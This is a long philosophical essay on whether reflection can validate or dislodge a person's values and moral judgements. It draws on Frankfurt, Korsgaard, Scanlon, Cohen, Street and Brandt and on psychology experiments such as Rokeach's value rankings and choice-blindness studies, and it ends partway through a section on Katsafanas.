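Frankfurt makes the authority of morality depend on what people care about. In *Morality and the Logic of Caring* (2006), her comment on his Tanner Lectures, Korsgaard answers that the logic of caring commits anyone who cares about anything to reasons that other people can share, and so to morality. The lectures and her comment appear together in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2006).

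Korsgaard's argument that reasons are not private suggests how this might work. If the cellist expects her upstairs neighbour to turn off his radio because she is practising, she can hardly insist that his need for sleep gives her no reason to stop.

In his lectures, Frankfurt says that a lover's reasons to help the one he loves take precedence, other things being equal, over reasons to help anyone else as much. He also doubts that morality could get its authority from reason, since we do not react to wrongdoers as we react to people who make mistakes in logic. If someone could prove that immoral conduct was irrational, he argues, this would let wrongdoers off the hook, because accepting a proof shows nothing about a person's character, while morality is supposed to reveal what kind of person someone is.

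This reply proves less than Frankfurt thinks. A person can follow an argument for treating others decently and then fail to live by it, and the failure reveals something about her character. But Frankfurt has a point against Korsgaard, because she does think the Mafioso's fault comes from ending his reflection too soon.

Blumenthal-Barby (2010), in a review of *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, argues that Korsgaard misunderstands Frankfurt's concept of the will and how he relates it to the self. For Frankfurt, the limits on a person's will define who she is, so it would be a mistake to picture a self separate from its loves that decides which to endorse. Korsgaard's example of the reflective agent encourages that picture, but her argument about shared reasons doesn't seem to depend on it, since the cellist makes the same demand on her neighbour whether she chose to love the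 cello or could not help it.

The step from one's own cares to other people's is as doubtful here as it was with the Mafioso, because the cellist could soundproof the room and ask her neighbour for nothing.

### Scanlon and Frankfurt on whether caring needs reasons

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon questions Frankfurt differently, by asking whether we can understand desire and caring without reasons. His *Reasons and Passions* discusses judgement-sensitive attitudes, which a fully rational person would have when she judged there was compelling reason for them, and would drop when she judged there was compelling reason against them. Belief is one example. Someone who believes her train leaves at nine stops believing it when she learns that the timetable is out of date.

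Scanlon thinks that most desires also involve a view about reasons. When he wants a second piece of chocolate cake, its taste seems to him to be a reason to eat it, and he can ask whether it is a good reason. He imagines a teacher who doesn't want a certain pupil to get a leading part in the school play, because her father is the teacher's hated rival and would enjoy seeing her in it. The father's pleasure keeps seeming to the teacher like a reason to deny her the part, even though he judges that it isn't one. Frankfurt thinks a passion has only force until the person takes some attitude towards it, whereas Scanlon thinks the teacher's desire already involves a claim about reasons, which the teacher can judge to be false.

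Scanlon applies the same idea to volitional necessity. Frankfurt had discussed Lord Fawn in Trollope's The Eustace Diamonds, who thinks it a good idea to question an estate steward about the behaviour of Fawn's fiancée. When he tries, every feeling in him revolts, and he cannot go on. Frankfurt takes this as a limit on Fawn's will. Scanlon says that Fawn is struck by a compelling reason to stop, which is that he would be discussing an intimate matter with a coarse man of low class. Fawn is no more free to conclude otherwise than someone considering whether broken bones are a reason not to jump out of a moving car.

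If Fawn's revulsion depends on his judgement, then he ought to lose it, so far as he is rational, when he sees that the steward's class is no reason to avoid the conversation. If the revulsion is a limit on his will, he might see this and still be unable to ask the question.

In his Tanner Lectures, given two years after Scanlon's essay, Frankfurt defends the second description. He says a person may think an action appropriate, or even required, and find when the time comes that he cannot do it. He rejects the view that such limits are responses to reasons that exist independently of us. Whether his account or Scanlon's fits Fawn's case better depends partly on what Fawn thinks the next morning. If he still believes he should have questioned the steward, his will did not follow his judgement, as Frankfurt supposes. If he is ashamed of having tried, Scanlon's explanation is more natural.

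Scanlon and Frankfurt are closer on love than this suggests. Scanlon agrees that a person needs no reasons for loving someone, and that offering any is often inappropriate. He distinguishes the grounds of love from what love involves, which is seeing certain things as reasons, such as the fact that one's child needs help. Frankfurt also thinks love involves this.

Frankfurt and Scanlon disagree about where the authority of what we care about comes from. Frankfurt says that a person who betrays what she loves also betrays herself. Scanlon finds this too self-referential, since if he betrayed someone he loved, he would be devastated at having betrayed that person rather than himself. He also thinks that there is generally a reason why something is valuable, and that an ideal has authority over him because of the value he sees in it. He suggests that Frankfurt may be stretching the idea of love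 by applying it to ideals. He admits he is puzzled that mentioning one's own commitment seems less out of place with an ideal than with a person, even though people are more likely to have reasons for adopting an ideal than for loving a person.

Scanlon's distinction seems right to me, and it limits how much Frankfurt can conclude from his examples of parents and children. A mother does not have to explain what is good about her son. But if someone asked the cellist what is good about playing the cello, she would have plenty to say, and if she came to think none of it was true, we would expect her feelings about playing to be affected. If they were not, Frankfurt's description would fit her better.

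### Where the questioning stops

Questioning stops at different points in these accounts, so they imply different things about which ends a person would keep if she reflected as well as anyone could.

| What she judges an end by | Where the questioning stops | Ends that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Her other cares (Frankfurt) | What she cannot help caring about | Wholehearted loves that rest on no mistake about herself or what she loves |
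| Her existing motives, corrected for error (Williams) | Motives that remain after she has corrected her beliefs and deliberated | Any end that passes, however strange |
| What all fully rational people would want (Smith) | The desires on which they would agree | Ends they would all endorse for someone in her circumstances, or none if they would not agree |
| Reasons that hold whatever anyone wants (Parfit, Scanlon) | Truths about what there is reason to want or do | Ends she has good reason to pursue, provided she can recognise those reasons |

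## Whether a value's origin counts against it

The cellist plays because her father insisted on it, and if he had insisted on the violin, she would probably love that instead. Frankfurt, Williams, Smith and Parfit disagree about what she should judge her playing by, but none tells her to look into how she came to it. Yet someone who learns that she holds a value only because her parents, her church or natural selection gave it to her may feel foolish for having lived by it.

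### Taking responsibility for what one did not choose

Frankfurt thinks a person becomes responsible for an attitude by identifying with it, whether or not she caused herself to have it. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they help to cause them, by voluntary acts that grow into habits. For Frankfurt, responsibility depends on a person's present effort to define and manage herself. So a man who spent years teaching himself to distrust strangers is responsible for having done so, but if he now renounces the habit and struggles against it, he is no longer responsible for its continuing presence or for what it makes him do.

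Frankfurt says that anything can cause love. Causes that nobody controlled, or even chance, could produce a person who stands wholeheartedly behind her own will. On this view, the cause of a love never discredits it by itself, though learning the cause can still give a person evidence about herself. If the cellist works out that she has been playing to win her father's approval, she may realise that playing was only ever a means and not a final end. Frankfurt counts this as a mistake about what she loves.

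A harder case for Frankfurt is a hypnotist who secretly gave a woman a wholehearted love of the cello last week. Fischer's account of responsibility excludes such secret manipulation, but Frankfurt seems to have to say that the love is hers if she stands behind it. He could reply that nobody designs her life from scratch, and that a father who gives a six-year-old a cello doesn't ask for her considered consent either. This is a good reply if the hypnotist left the woman able to examine the love and perhaps lose it. If he also removed her capacity for doubt, most of us would think that he had wronged her and that her wholeheartedness didn't show the love was hers. Frankfurt has trouble explaining why, since he thinks a person is wholehearted enough if she has no wish to change.

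### The woman who cannot bring herself to divorce

Watson imagines a person raised to think that people should never divorce. She sees no justification for staying in her own marriage, yet her aversion to divorce persists. In a similar example, someone feels compunction at the thought of moving away from her family, although she has considered her duties and interests and does not judge that she ought to stay.

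An unhappy wife may say that divorce is wicked and feel guilty if she sees a lawyer, and she could easily take these feelings for values. Watson classes such attitudes with hunger and anger because they exist independently of what the person judges. He says, using Freud's terms, that she can be as dissociated from her superego as from her appetites. The superego is the part of the mind that carries the demands of parents and society. Similarly, someone with a puritan upbringing may think sexual pleasure well worth pursuing and still be inhibited about it.

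The wife's aversion is not one of her values because no judgement she now makes supports it. Watson is describing attitudes that rest solely on acculturation. Suppose another woman with the same upbringing has thought about marriage and believes that people should keep their vows because others build their lives around them. She does value staying married, even though her parents gave her the idea. When Watson says valuing and desiring differ in their source, he means why a person wants something now, not how she first came to want it.

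Learning where her aversion came from may still help the unhappy wife. She may have assumed that so strong a feeling must be a response to some reason she could not put into words, but her upbringing explains its strength without one. The other woman's position is less secure than Watson's account suggests. Her parents may have taught her what to count as a good reason as well as what to think about divorce, in which case she is checking one part of her upbringing against another.

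### Turning a faculty on itself

Korsgaard reconstructs from Hume's *Treatise* a way of assessing the standards themselves. She calls a judgement that claims authority over us a verdict, and the mental operation that produces it a faculty. For example, we form beliefs with the understanding, and approve or disapprove of characters with the moral sense. On this test, a faculty's verdicts have authority if we reach a favourable verdict when we apply the faculty to its own workings.

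The understanding fails this test. For Hume a belief is a lively feeling of conviction, and the longer we reason about whether our reasoning is likely to reach the truth, the weaker that conviction becomes. The moral sense passes because, Hume thinks, our moral feelings grow stronger when we use it to judge its own origin. He traces moral approval to sympathy, through which we share the pleasures and pains that a person's character brings to those around her, and he thinks our moral sense finds only what is "great and good" in this origin.

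Hume's optimism depends on the particular origin he found. The satirist Bernard Mandeville had written that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard points out that showing something was invented does not show that it is unreal. She objects that, whether or not Mandeville's story is plausible, our commitment to morality would not survive our believing it, since nobody would give up what she most wants just because some politician wanted her kept quiet. Hume conceded that a true theory of morality could be harmful in this way, and he expected that people would then bury it in "eternal silence and oblivion".

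A causal explanation of a value does not always count against it. Some philosophers argue that we need not believe in moral facts, because a person's upbringing is enough to explain why she disapproves of killing. Korsgaard replies that we can also explain people's beliefs by their causes, without mentioning their reasons. If that showed there were no reasons for belief, there would be no reason to believe the philosophers' argument.

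Self-approval may seem too easy to achieve. Francis Hutcheson, from whom Korsgaard thinks Hume took the idea, considered a moral sense that approved of malice, and a person who had one might be delighted with it. Hutcheson answered that we can judge a moral sense only from the viewpoints of the moral sense itself, benevolence and self-interest, and that we cannot step outside all three and still ask whether something is good. The malicious person might do badly by self-interest because, as Hume argued, kind feelings are pleasant and make other people like us. But someone like Caligula, if he was lucky enough, could do well by self-interest too. A person who passes Hume's test has learned that her ways of judging do not undermine one another. She may still doubt a particular verdict, as Korsgaard's lawyer did when she approved of justice in general but saw no harm in one secret injustice.

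### Cohen's twins

Hume's test does not settle what a person should think when she meets someone whose upbringing led to the opposite conviction. G. A. Cohen, who devised the Mafioso example, worried about this in his own case. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he imagines identical twins raised apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each already knows how to answer the other's arguments. Each then realises that if they had changed places, she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep their opposed convictions, although neither has heard a new argument. The same problem arises for people without a twin, because they can imagine having one who was raised differently.

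Cohen grew up in a communist home in the working-class Jewish part of Montreal and remained an uncompromising egalitarian. He admitted that if he had grown up in the upper-middle-class Jewish part of the city, he might have held less radical views that were just as well justified.

His other example is drier. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true merely because of what words mean, from synthetic truths, which are true for some more substantial reason. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic if anything is. Cohen later worked hard at the arguments against the distinction by Willard Van Orman Quine, of Harvard, and decided that they were not good. But most people of his generation who studied philosophy at Harvard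 agreed with Quine, and Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. In some sense, then, he believed in the distinction because he went to Oxford, which is no reason to believe in it.

He put the difficulty as an argument:

1. It is not rational to believe one thing in preference to a rival when you know that you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason to if you cannot justifiably think your grounds better than other people's grounds for the rival.
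3. Many people who still believe what they grew up believing can come to see that upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they hold their belief and not the rival.

It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen was unsure whether the argument was sound, but he found the premises hard to fault. He did not think upbringing always creates the problem. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round can admit that he would have learned otherwise in a flat-earth household. This need not trouble him, because his grounds are overwhelmingly better.

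In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply to Cohen that borrows his title, Boot argues that a reflective person who has compared the arguments and kept her view thinks her grounds are better, as Cohen did after reading Quine. Boot notes that reflection also leads some people away from what they learned as children, as when Hume gave up his Presbyterian faith. He distinguishes what first caused a belief from what sustains it now, and thinks the rationality of keeping the belief depends on what sustains it. He adds that a person's own belief has survived her reflection and the rival belief has not, so she need not give evidence that fails to convince her the same weight as evidence that does.

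Much of this does not answer Cohen's point. He had already granted that his believers had reflected and had grounds. He was disturbed that people who reflected equally well ended up on opposite sides, and that neither side could explain this except by upbringing. Boot tries to show that the argument has absurd results. Harry, who was taught at Harvard to reject the distinction, changes his mind and accepts it, while Gerald learns to accept it at Oxford and never changes. Boot says that Cohen must call Gerald irrational and Harry rational, although they now believe the same thing. But Cohen says that a belief's being due to upbringing is neither necessary nor sufficient for its being irrational. If Harry cannot justifiably think his grounds are better than those of his friends at Harvard, the first two premises already imply that his belief is irrational.

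Boot's concession at the end is more helpful. He accepts that upbringing may shape how a person reflects as well as what she believes, so that her belief and her reflection strengthen each other. He concludes that such beliefs can be rational as long as she does not treat them as certain. This seems right about the twins. Each has some reason to keep her faith, because it seems to her to have the better arguments, but less reason than before she met her sister.

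Cohen was writing about beliefs, and not every value contradicts its alternatives as Catholic doctrine does. His egalitarianism contradicts the view that large inequalities are fair, so his imaginary twin is a problem for him. But if the cellist had a twin who grew up among painters and devoted her life to painting, each could think the other's life worthwhile. The cellist would learn that she might have loved something else, which is no reason to doubt that music is worth spending her evenings on.

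### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Cohen's twins differ in their childhoods, but all human beings share the same evolutionary history. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution has greatly influenced what people value, and that realists about value, such as Parfit, cannot satisfactorily explain how this influence relates to the evaluative truths they believe in.

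Nearly everyone is convinced that parents have reason to look after their children. Evolution would explain this, because ancestors who felt this way fed and protected their children and so left more descendants. The explanation works equally well whether or not the conviction is true. If realists say that evolution had nothing to do with evaluative truth, they have to say that any true values we hold are a matter of luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. If realists say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths, they are making a scientific claim, which Street thinks is a bad one because we can explain the same facts without it.

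Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the claim that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a given normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. For example, if pain is bad, evolution happened to lead us to a truth by making us dislike injury. If it isn't, we are mistaken, and realists always had to allow for that possibility. A sceptic will rightly object that this does not tell us which situation we are in, but if Hutcheson was right, nobody can check all her values from a position outside them.

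*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a 2011 Harvard course handout, records the common response that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. The response resembles Korsgaard's answer to people who explain morality by upbringing. The parallel between the two kinds of reasons is imperfect, though. An ancestor who was wrong about where the cliff ended left fewer descendants, so we can see why evolution would have made people fairly good at weighing evidence. It is harder to see why an ancestor who was wrong about value would have left fewer descendants, so long as her mistakes led her to feed her children.

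Street argues against realist theories of value, and she does not conclude that people should give up their values. She holds that antirealist theories can reconcile evaluative truth with the many nonrational causes of our judgements. If a person's reasons depend on her own values, as Street later argued in defending the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, then there was no independent truth that evolution could have caused us to miss. A mother who accepts all this can change her mind about why her son matters and go on loving him as before. She would have to doubt nearly everything she values only if she accepted Street's argument and still believed that her son's claim on her has to come from a truth independent of all human attitudes.

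### What the cellist might find in her father's letters

Suppose the cellist is reading her late father's letters, and in one he admits that he made up the story that her grandmother was a cellist who had wanted her to play. If she has been playing to carry on her grandmother's music, she has lost her reason for playing, and even Hume would expect her to lose the desire, because it depended on a false belief.

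In another letter the father says he chose the cello because it impressed his clients. This is a shabby motive, but she has never played for that reason. If she finds the Bach suites beautiful, the letter does not make them any less so. A shabby origin undermines a value when it leaves the person with no reason of her own, as Korsgaard thought Mandeville's story would. The fact that something must have caused her to love the cello is no reason to give it up either, because the same would be true of anything she took up instead.

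The letters might also reveal that for years he praised every hour she practised and ridiculed her other interests, until she could hardly take any criticism of the cello seriously. This would not show that playing is a waste of time, but it would give her less reason to be reassured that she has always approved of her playing on reflection, since she would probably have approved of it whatever its merits. Training that shaped both an AI system's goals and the standards by which it assessed them would raise the same problem. The cellist cannot put aside all her standards at once, but she can rely more on those that owe least to her father, and she can talk to people who gave up the instrument and are glad they did. If she can answer their doubts, she has a better reason to go on playing than she had before she read the letters. If she can't, she should take those doubts more seriously than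 she would have before.

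## Whether a rejected value loses its hold on the agent

Suppose the cellist cannot answer the people who gave up the instrument. She concludes that playing was never worth the hours she gave it, and she still thinks so a month later. She no longer sees the cello as a reason to practise, so it has lost its authority, but it may have kept its force. At eight in the evening she may feel restless until she opens the case, and a missed week may bother her as much as before.

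On Watson's account, a cellist who sincerely disclaims playing stops valuing it, even if it goes on moving her. But if she still practises four evenings a week, reflection has changed little besides her opinion of her life. Anyone who expects reflection to change how a person lives must also claim that an end tends to lose its motivating force once it has lost its authority.

### What an ideally rational person would feel

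Scanlon ties authority and force together more closely than most, since he holds that a fully rational person drops a judgement-sensitive attitude when she judges that reasons do not support it. In What We Owe to Each Other (1998), he specifies that the reasons must be "of the appropriate kind", which excludes bribes. If a man pays a critic to admire his paintings, she has a reason to wish she admired them, but the money has no bearing on whether they are good.

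Belief, fear, anger and admiration are judgement-sensitive attitudes, as is the view that fame is worth seeking, but hunger is not. Someone who has just finished a large lunch may judge that she has no reason to eat and still feel hungry, without any fault in her reasoning. But if the cellist still treats a missed evening as a failure after judging that playing doesn't matter, her attitude conflicts with her judgement. Scanlon reserves "irrational" for conflicts of this sort. A person who overlooks a good reason is mistaken, but she is irrational only if she recognises the reason and it does not affect her as it should.

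Scanlon gives examples of people who fall short of the ideal. Someone may know that a man who acts like a loyal friend is really a deceiver, yet be so affected by his warmth that she starts to rely on him again when they are together. Scanlon also describes wanting a new computer and eagerly reading the advertisements while believing that it would do him no real good. The desire keeps directing his attention to the computer's attractions after he has judged that they are no reason to buy it.

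Scanlon defines these attitudes by what an ideally rational person would do, so his account implies that the cellist's restlessness ought to stop, but not that it will. He does think that a rational creature's judgments regularly affect what it goes on to think and do. But a regular connection can have many exceptions, and they may be most common among attitudes a person has had since she was six.

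### Desires that fade under the facts

In A Theory of the Good and the Right (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt asks what would happen to a desire if a person repeatedly brought the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy. It uses only facts and logic, and nobody tries to persuade the person that her desire is bad. Brandt calls the desire irrational if it would fade and rational if it would survive.

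Brandt expected some desires to fade because of how people acquire them. Suppose a boy's parents scolded him whenever he played, and as a man he feels uneasy on every holiday because he learned to connect play with disapproval. Each time the unease returns, he can remind himself that nobody will scold him now, and that his parents objected to noise in a small flat, not to enjoyment in general. Brandt thought that with enough repetition the unease would weaken, much as an animal stops responding to a bell when no food follows it.

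*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask which post he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy, and expects the answer to settle what he should want, choose and pursue. But the answer may depend on how the professor pictures the facts. He may want to go if he pictures the beaches every morning for a month, and to stay if he pictures the traffic. Both are relevant, and he can't picture every fact equally vividly.

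Brandt also saw that his test might condemn too much. People learn most of their likes from a few particular experiences, and it is conceivable that almost any liking would shrink if a person kept reminding herself how those experiences differed from the present one. He therefore said that a desire is irrational only to the extent that such reminders "would actually diminish it". Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, replies that he has drawn no distinction at all, because a claim about what would actually happen is still hypothetical. This seems too quick, because the claim that a glass would break if someone dropped it is stronger than the claim that it conceivably might, and we can support the stronger claim by dropping similar glasses.

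A greater difficulty is that a desire may fade or survive for reasons that have little to do with its merits. If the cellist spent every evening picturing sore fingers, wrong notes and the price of strings, she might well lose her love of playing. A smoker's craving might survive many photographs of diseased lungs, and Brandt's test would then count it as more rational than the cellist's love of playing.

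Many people who are afraid of spiders know that the spider in the bath is harmless. Knowing this has not removed their fear, so therapists treat them by exposing them to spiders gradually and repeatedly. If values work the same way, the cellist's verdict on her playing would only begin a longer process, and she would have to remind herself of her reasons at eight o'clock on many evenings.

### Williams on losing a concept

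Brandt's patient loses a desire when he attends to the facts. Williams thought that reflection could also deprive people of ethical knowledge. In Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy (1985), he discusses concepts such as cowardice, treachery and gratitude, which describe an action and also give people a reason for or against it. He imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members use such concepts carefully and rarely reflect on them in general terms. When one of them calls a man a coward, the facts about the man guide the judgement, and the others can correct it if it is wrong. Williams thinks these people know that the man is a coward.

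Williams concludes that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. In a village where ignoring an insult is dishonourable, for example, everyone may know that a certain uncle acted dishonourably because he once ignored one. Then someone asks whether they should think in terms of honour at all, and a generation later the villagers have come to think the idea foolish. They have learned nothing new about what the uncle did, but none of them would now say or think that he acted dishonourably, so they can no longer assert something they used to know. Williams points out that this is un-Socratic, since Socrates held that the unexamined life was not worth living.

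Williams rejects the objection that if the villagers' belief could not survive the question, it was never knowledge. He argues that the objection reads into their judgement about the uncle a claim that honour would stand up to general reflection, when they had only applied a concept they shared. He also doubts that they could go back to living by honour. A villager who takes up honour again because traditional people seem happier is not living as his grandfather did, because he has chosen honour for its effects.

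Williams describes how some values disappear better than Brandt does, because on his account nobody has to refute them or picture anything vividly. But he is writing about whole societies over long periods, and about what people can sincerely judge. A man who has given up the idea of honour may still feel his face burn when someone insults him in front of his friends. So honour could lose its authority for the villagers within a few years but keep some of its force for the rest of their lives.

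### Rokeach's experiments with value rankings

Psychologists have tried to measure what happens to people's values when they examine them. Milton Rokeach's *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior* (1971) describes a method that he and his colleagues at Michigan State University had been developing since 1966. Rokeach tried to make people aware of inconsistencies that already existed among their own values and attitudes. Earlier experimenters had induced people to act against their attitudes, or told them that people they admired disagreed with them.

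Students ranked eighteen goals by their importance as guiding principles, then saw how other students had ranked them. Students who had taken part in civil rights demonstrations ranked freedom sixth and equality fifth. Those who sympathised but had never taken part ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and those who were unsympathetic ranked freedom second and equality seventeenth. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights perhaps cared a lot about their own freedom but were indifferent to other people's. Each student could see which group his own ranking resembled. Afterwards students ranked freedom and equality higher and became more favourable to civil rights, and some of these changes were still measurable seventeen months later.

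The students noticed a conflict and their values changed to remove it, but this may not be the success for reflection that it appears to be. In Rokeach's theory, the important conflict is between a person's view of himself and his view of how he is behaving, rather than between two beliefs, and he changes because he has become dissatisfied with himself. A student might raise equality from eleventh to fifth because he has seen that other people's freedom matters as much as his own, or because he dislikes looking selfish. His new ranking would be the same in either case.

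McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, examined which parts of Rokeach's procedure were necessary to change values. He tested 300 student volunteers on their values, racial attitudes and moral reasoning. Three weeks later he randomly assigned them to a control group or one of four treatments, and four weeks after that he retested their values and racial attitudes. One treatment gave students their own rankings, their peers' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation. Each of the other three left out one of these. Students who did not see their peers' rankings, and students who did not hear the interpretation, showed no significant change in how they ranked freedom or equality.

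McLellan had expected students would not need to see their own rankings, because they already knew what they preferred. He thought they needed the interpretation because people defend themselves against noticing that their values conflict with their picture of themselves. If so, someone who reflects alone is at a serious disadvantage, because she has to supply the unwelcome interpretation herself.

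McLellan also used Lawrence Kohlberg's test, which sorts people into levels by how they reason about moral dilemmas. Students at the highest level had the most stable values, and students' values were more alike at each higher level. Frankfurt would expect the stability, and Smith's theory of convergence would lead us to look for the similarity. The evidence is thin, though, because the students all came from one university. Kohlberg's test also rates some ways of thinking about morality as more advanced than others, so students who scored highly may have shared a moral outlook as well as a skill.

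### When people look for their reasons

Rokeach's students heard from someone else what was wrong with their rankings, whereas in the three experiments of *Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998), people looked for the reasons behind their own values. Maio and Olson suspected that values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so that people have few arguments for them. In *Values* (2002), a lecture on this work, Maio pointed out that people use values as premises. One person may oppose abortion because of the sanctity of life and another may support it because of freedom, and both can argue this way for years without having to defend the values themselves.

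In Maio and Olson's first experiment, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed how they rated those values. Maio and Olson would expect this only if people lacked support for the values. In the second experiment, they gave some participants supporting considerations, and analysing reasons changed the values only of participants who had received none. This fits the view that valuing involves a belief about reasons. If people simply cared about equality in the way the father Frankfurt describes cares about his children, it is not obvious why a few minutes of looking for reasons should have changed their ratings, or why being given arguments should have kept those ratings steady.

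The third experiment makes it less clear that the values themselves had changed. Analysing reasons had its effect across a range of individual differences. But among high self-monitors, people who adjust how they present themselves to suit the company, ratings given after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well than ratings given before it. These participants may have changed what they said about a value without changing their related attitudes. Failing to think of a good reason for equality in ten minutes is also weak evidence that there isn't one.

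Some people do the opposite and keep a moral judgement after they have run out of reasons for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made this famous as "moral dumbfounding". Someone hears a story in which an act breaks a taboo but harms nobody. She condemns the act, admits she cannot say why, but still condemns it. Many writers have taken this as evidence that feelings and intuitions produce moral judgements and that reasons come afterwards.

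Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, argue that reasons do play a part in dumbfounded judgements. A participant may not believe that the act was as harmless as the story claims, or she may condemn it because it could so easily have gone badly. She could still hold either view after the experimenter repeats that nobody was hurt. Dumbfounding would show that a judgement can survive without authority only if the person had come to think there was no reason for it, and someone who cannot give a reason may still think there is one.

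### How rarely reasons change a decision

Giving people better reasons does not seem to help much either. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in moral dilemmas, examined reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their decisions more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small. Whichever reasons they saw, participants were more likely to keep their first decision than to change it, and that decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

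It can be sensible to stick to a decision in a dilemma, because there are reasons on each side and a participant may have considered the opposing ones before she first chose. But Stanley and colleagues found that participants rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it, regardless of how they said they had made the choice. So the initial decision seems to have influenced how good the reasons looked. Participants rarely rejected their view in these dilemmas, so the question of whether a rejected view would keep its force did not often arise.

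People do change their moral judgements, often without any reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) recruited 461 people, nearly all British, and got usable answers from 288 of them in two sessions six to eight days apart. In each session participants read the same six stories, in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, and rated on a seven-point scale whether he should. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second session to make it harder for people to remember their answers. About 49 per cent of the ratings changed between sessions, and 14 per cent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The share that crossed ranged from 8 per cent in a story about a transplant to 20 per cent in one about gas.

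They then invited the same people back and asked whether second thoughts or discussion had changed their minds. These explained few of the changes. The instability is not confined to artificial stories, since Rehren (2020) had found it in people's agreement with general moral statements, and there too reasons could not easily account for it. Sayre-McCord and Smith had earlier warned that an unstable desire may or may not reflect good thinking. Most of the instability in moral judgement, at least over a week, does not seem to come from good thinking.

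Other researchers have found that reasons do influence moral beliefs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which some people gave up a moral belief when they met a compelling argument against it, or when they realised that it conflicted with a general principle they accepted. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that students' views changed on matters such as abortion and eating meat. A philosophy teacher has more time than an experimenter with a list of reasons, and can reply to a student who thinks she has found a way to avoid the conclusion. Such teaching is closer to what Brandt had in mind, although he would have had the student rehearse facts, not arguments.

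Thinking about reasons can also make people hold more firmly to norms they already have. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked participants to think about their reasons while judging moral dilemmas, and found that this made their judgements more sensitive to moral norms. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, the researchers did not control which reasons participants thought of, so it is unclear what kind of reasoning was responsible. If the participants mostly recalled childhood rules, then doing so strengthened the norms they were raised with.

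### Arguing for the opposite view

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 Swedish passers-by in a park, aged 17 to 69, to fill in a survey on a clipboard, rating their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Of these participants, 81 rated general principles, such as whether society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other 79 rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

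The experimenters had glued a slip of paper over part of the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off the page, uncovering reversed versions of some of the statements. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted", but the rating was unchanged. The participant then read three of his answers aloud, two of them reversed, and explained them. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter first restated the position by asking "so you do agree that…?"

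Sixty-nine per cent of the participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Three raters, who did not know which answers had been reversed, judged what position each explanation supported, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the reversed ratings. The reversals that participants missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their answer had been at either end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely than others to notice the reversals.

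These results are a problem for Watson's view that a person's values are what she would put forward in a cool moment as part of a defensible life. The participants were under no time pressure, and the experimenters had told them that nobody would judge their opinions. Many still defended opposite positions within a few minutes. So even when a person gives good reasons for a view, we cannot be sure that she holds it for those reasons, or even that she held it earlier that day.

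Reasons still have some effect. Hall and colleagues point out that if people judged by gut feeling, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them. They conclude that argument seems to matter more than some theories of moral sentiment allow. Their participants were in effect persuading themselves. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that experimenters have reproduced choice blindness in a variety of domains. People sometimes show a stronger preference for an option they rejected, seconds after an experimenter switches it for the one they chose. Hall and colleagues suggest that the reversed opinions might have lasted if they had not told participants about the trick.

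An answer to one question about surveillance is also a poor example of a deep end. Changing a word on a form would not convince the cellist that she had always hated music. Politically active participants were better at noticing the reversals when the statements concerned current issues than when they were abstract, which suggests that involvement in a subject offers some protection. Bardi and Goodwin say that values probably develop from a person's needs, temperament, culture, upbringing and experiences, and that they motivate people much as needs do. If so, a value someone has lived by has supports besides her arguments for it, and those may remain after she rejects the arguments.

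### Whether reflection suspends a motive

Korsgaard holds that when a person steps back from an impulse, it no longer controls her while she decides whether it gives her a reason to act. Paul Katsafanas disputes this in "Activity and Passivity in Reflective Agency" (2011). He agrees that people can stop and think before acting on a motive, but argues that the motive can still affect which facts they notice, how the options look to them and how much weight each consideration seems to have.

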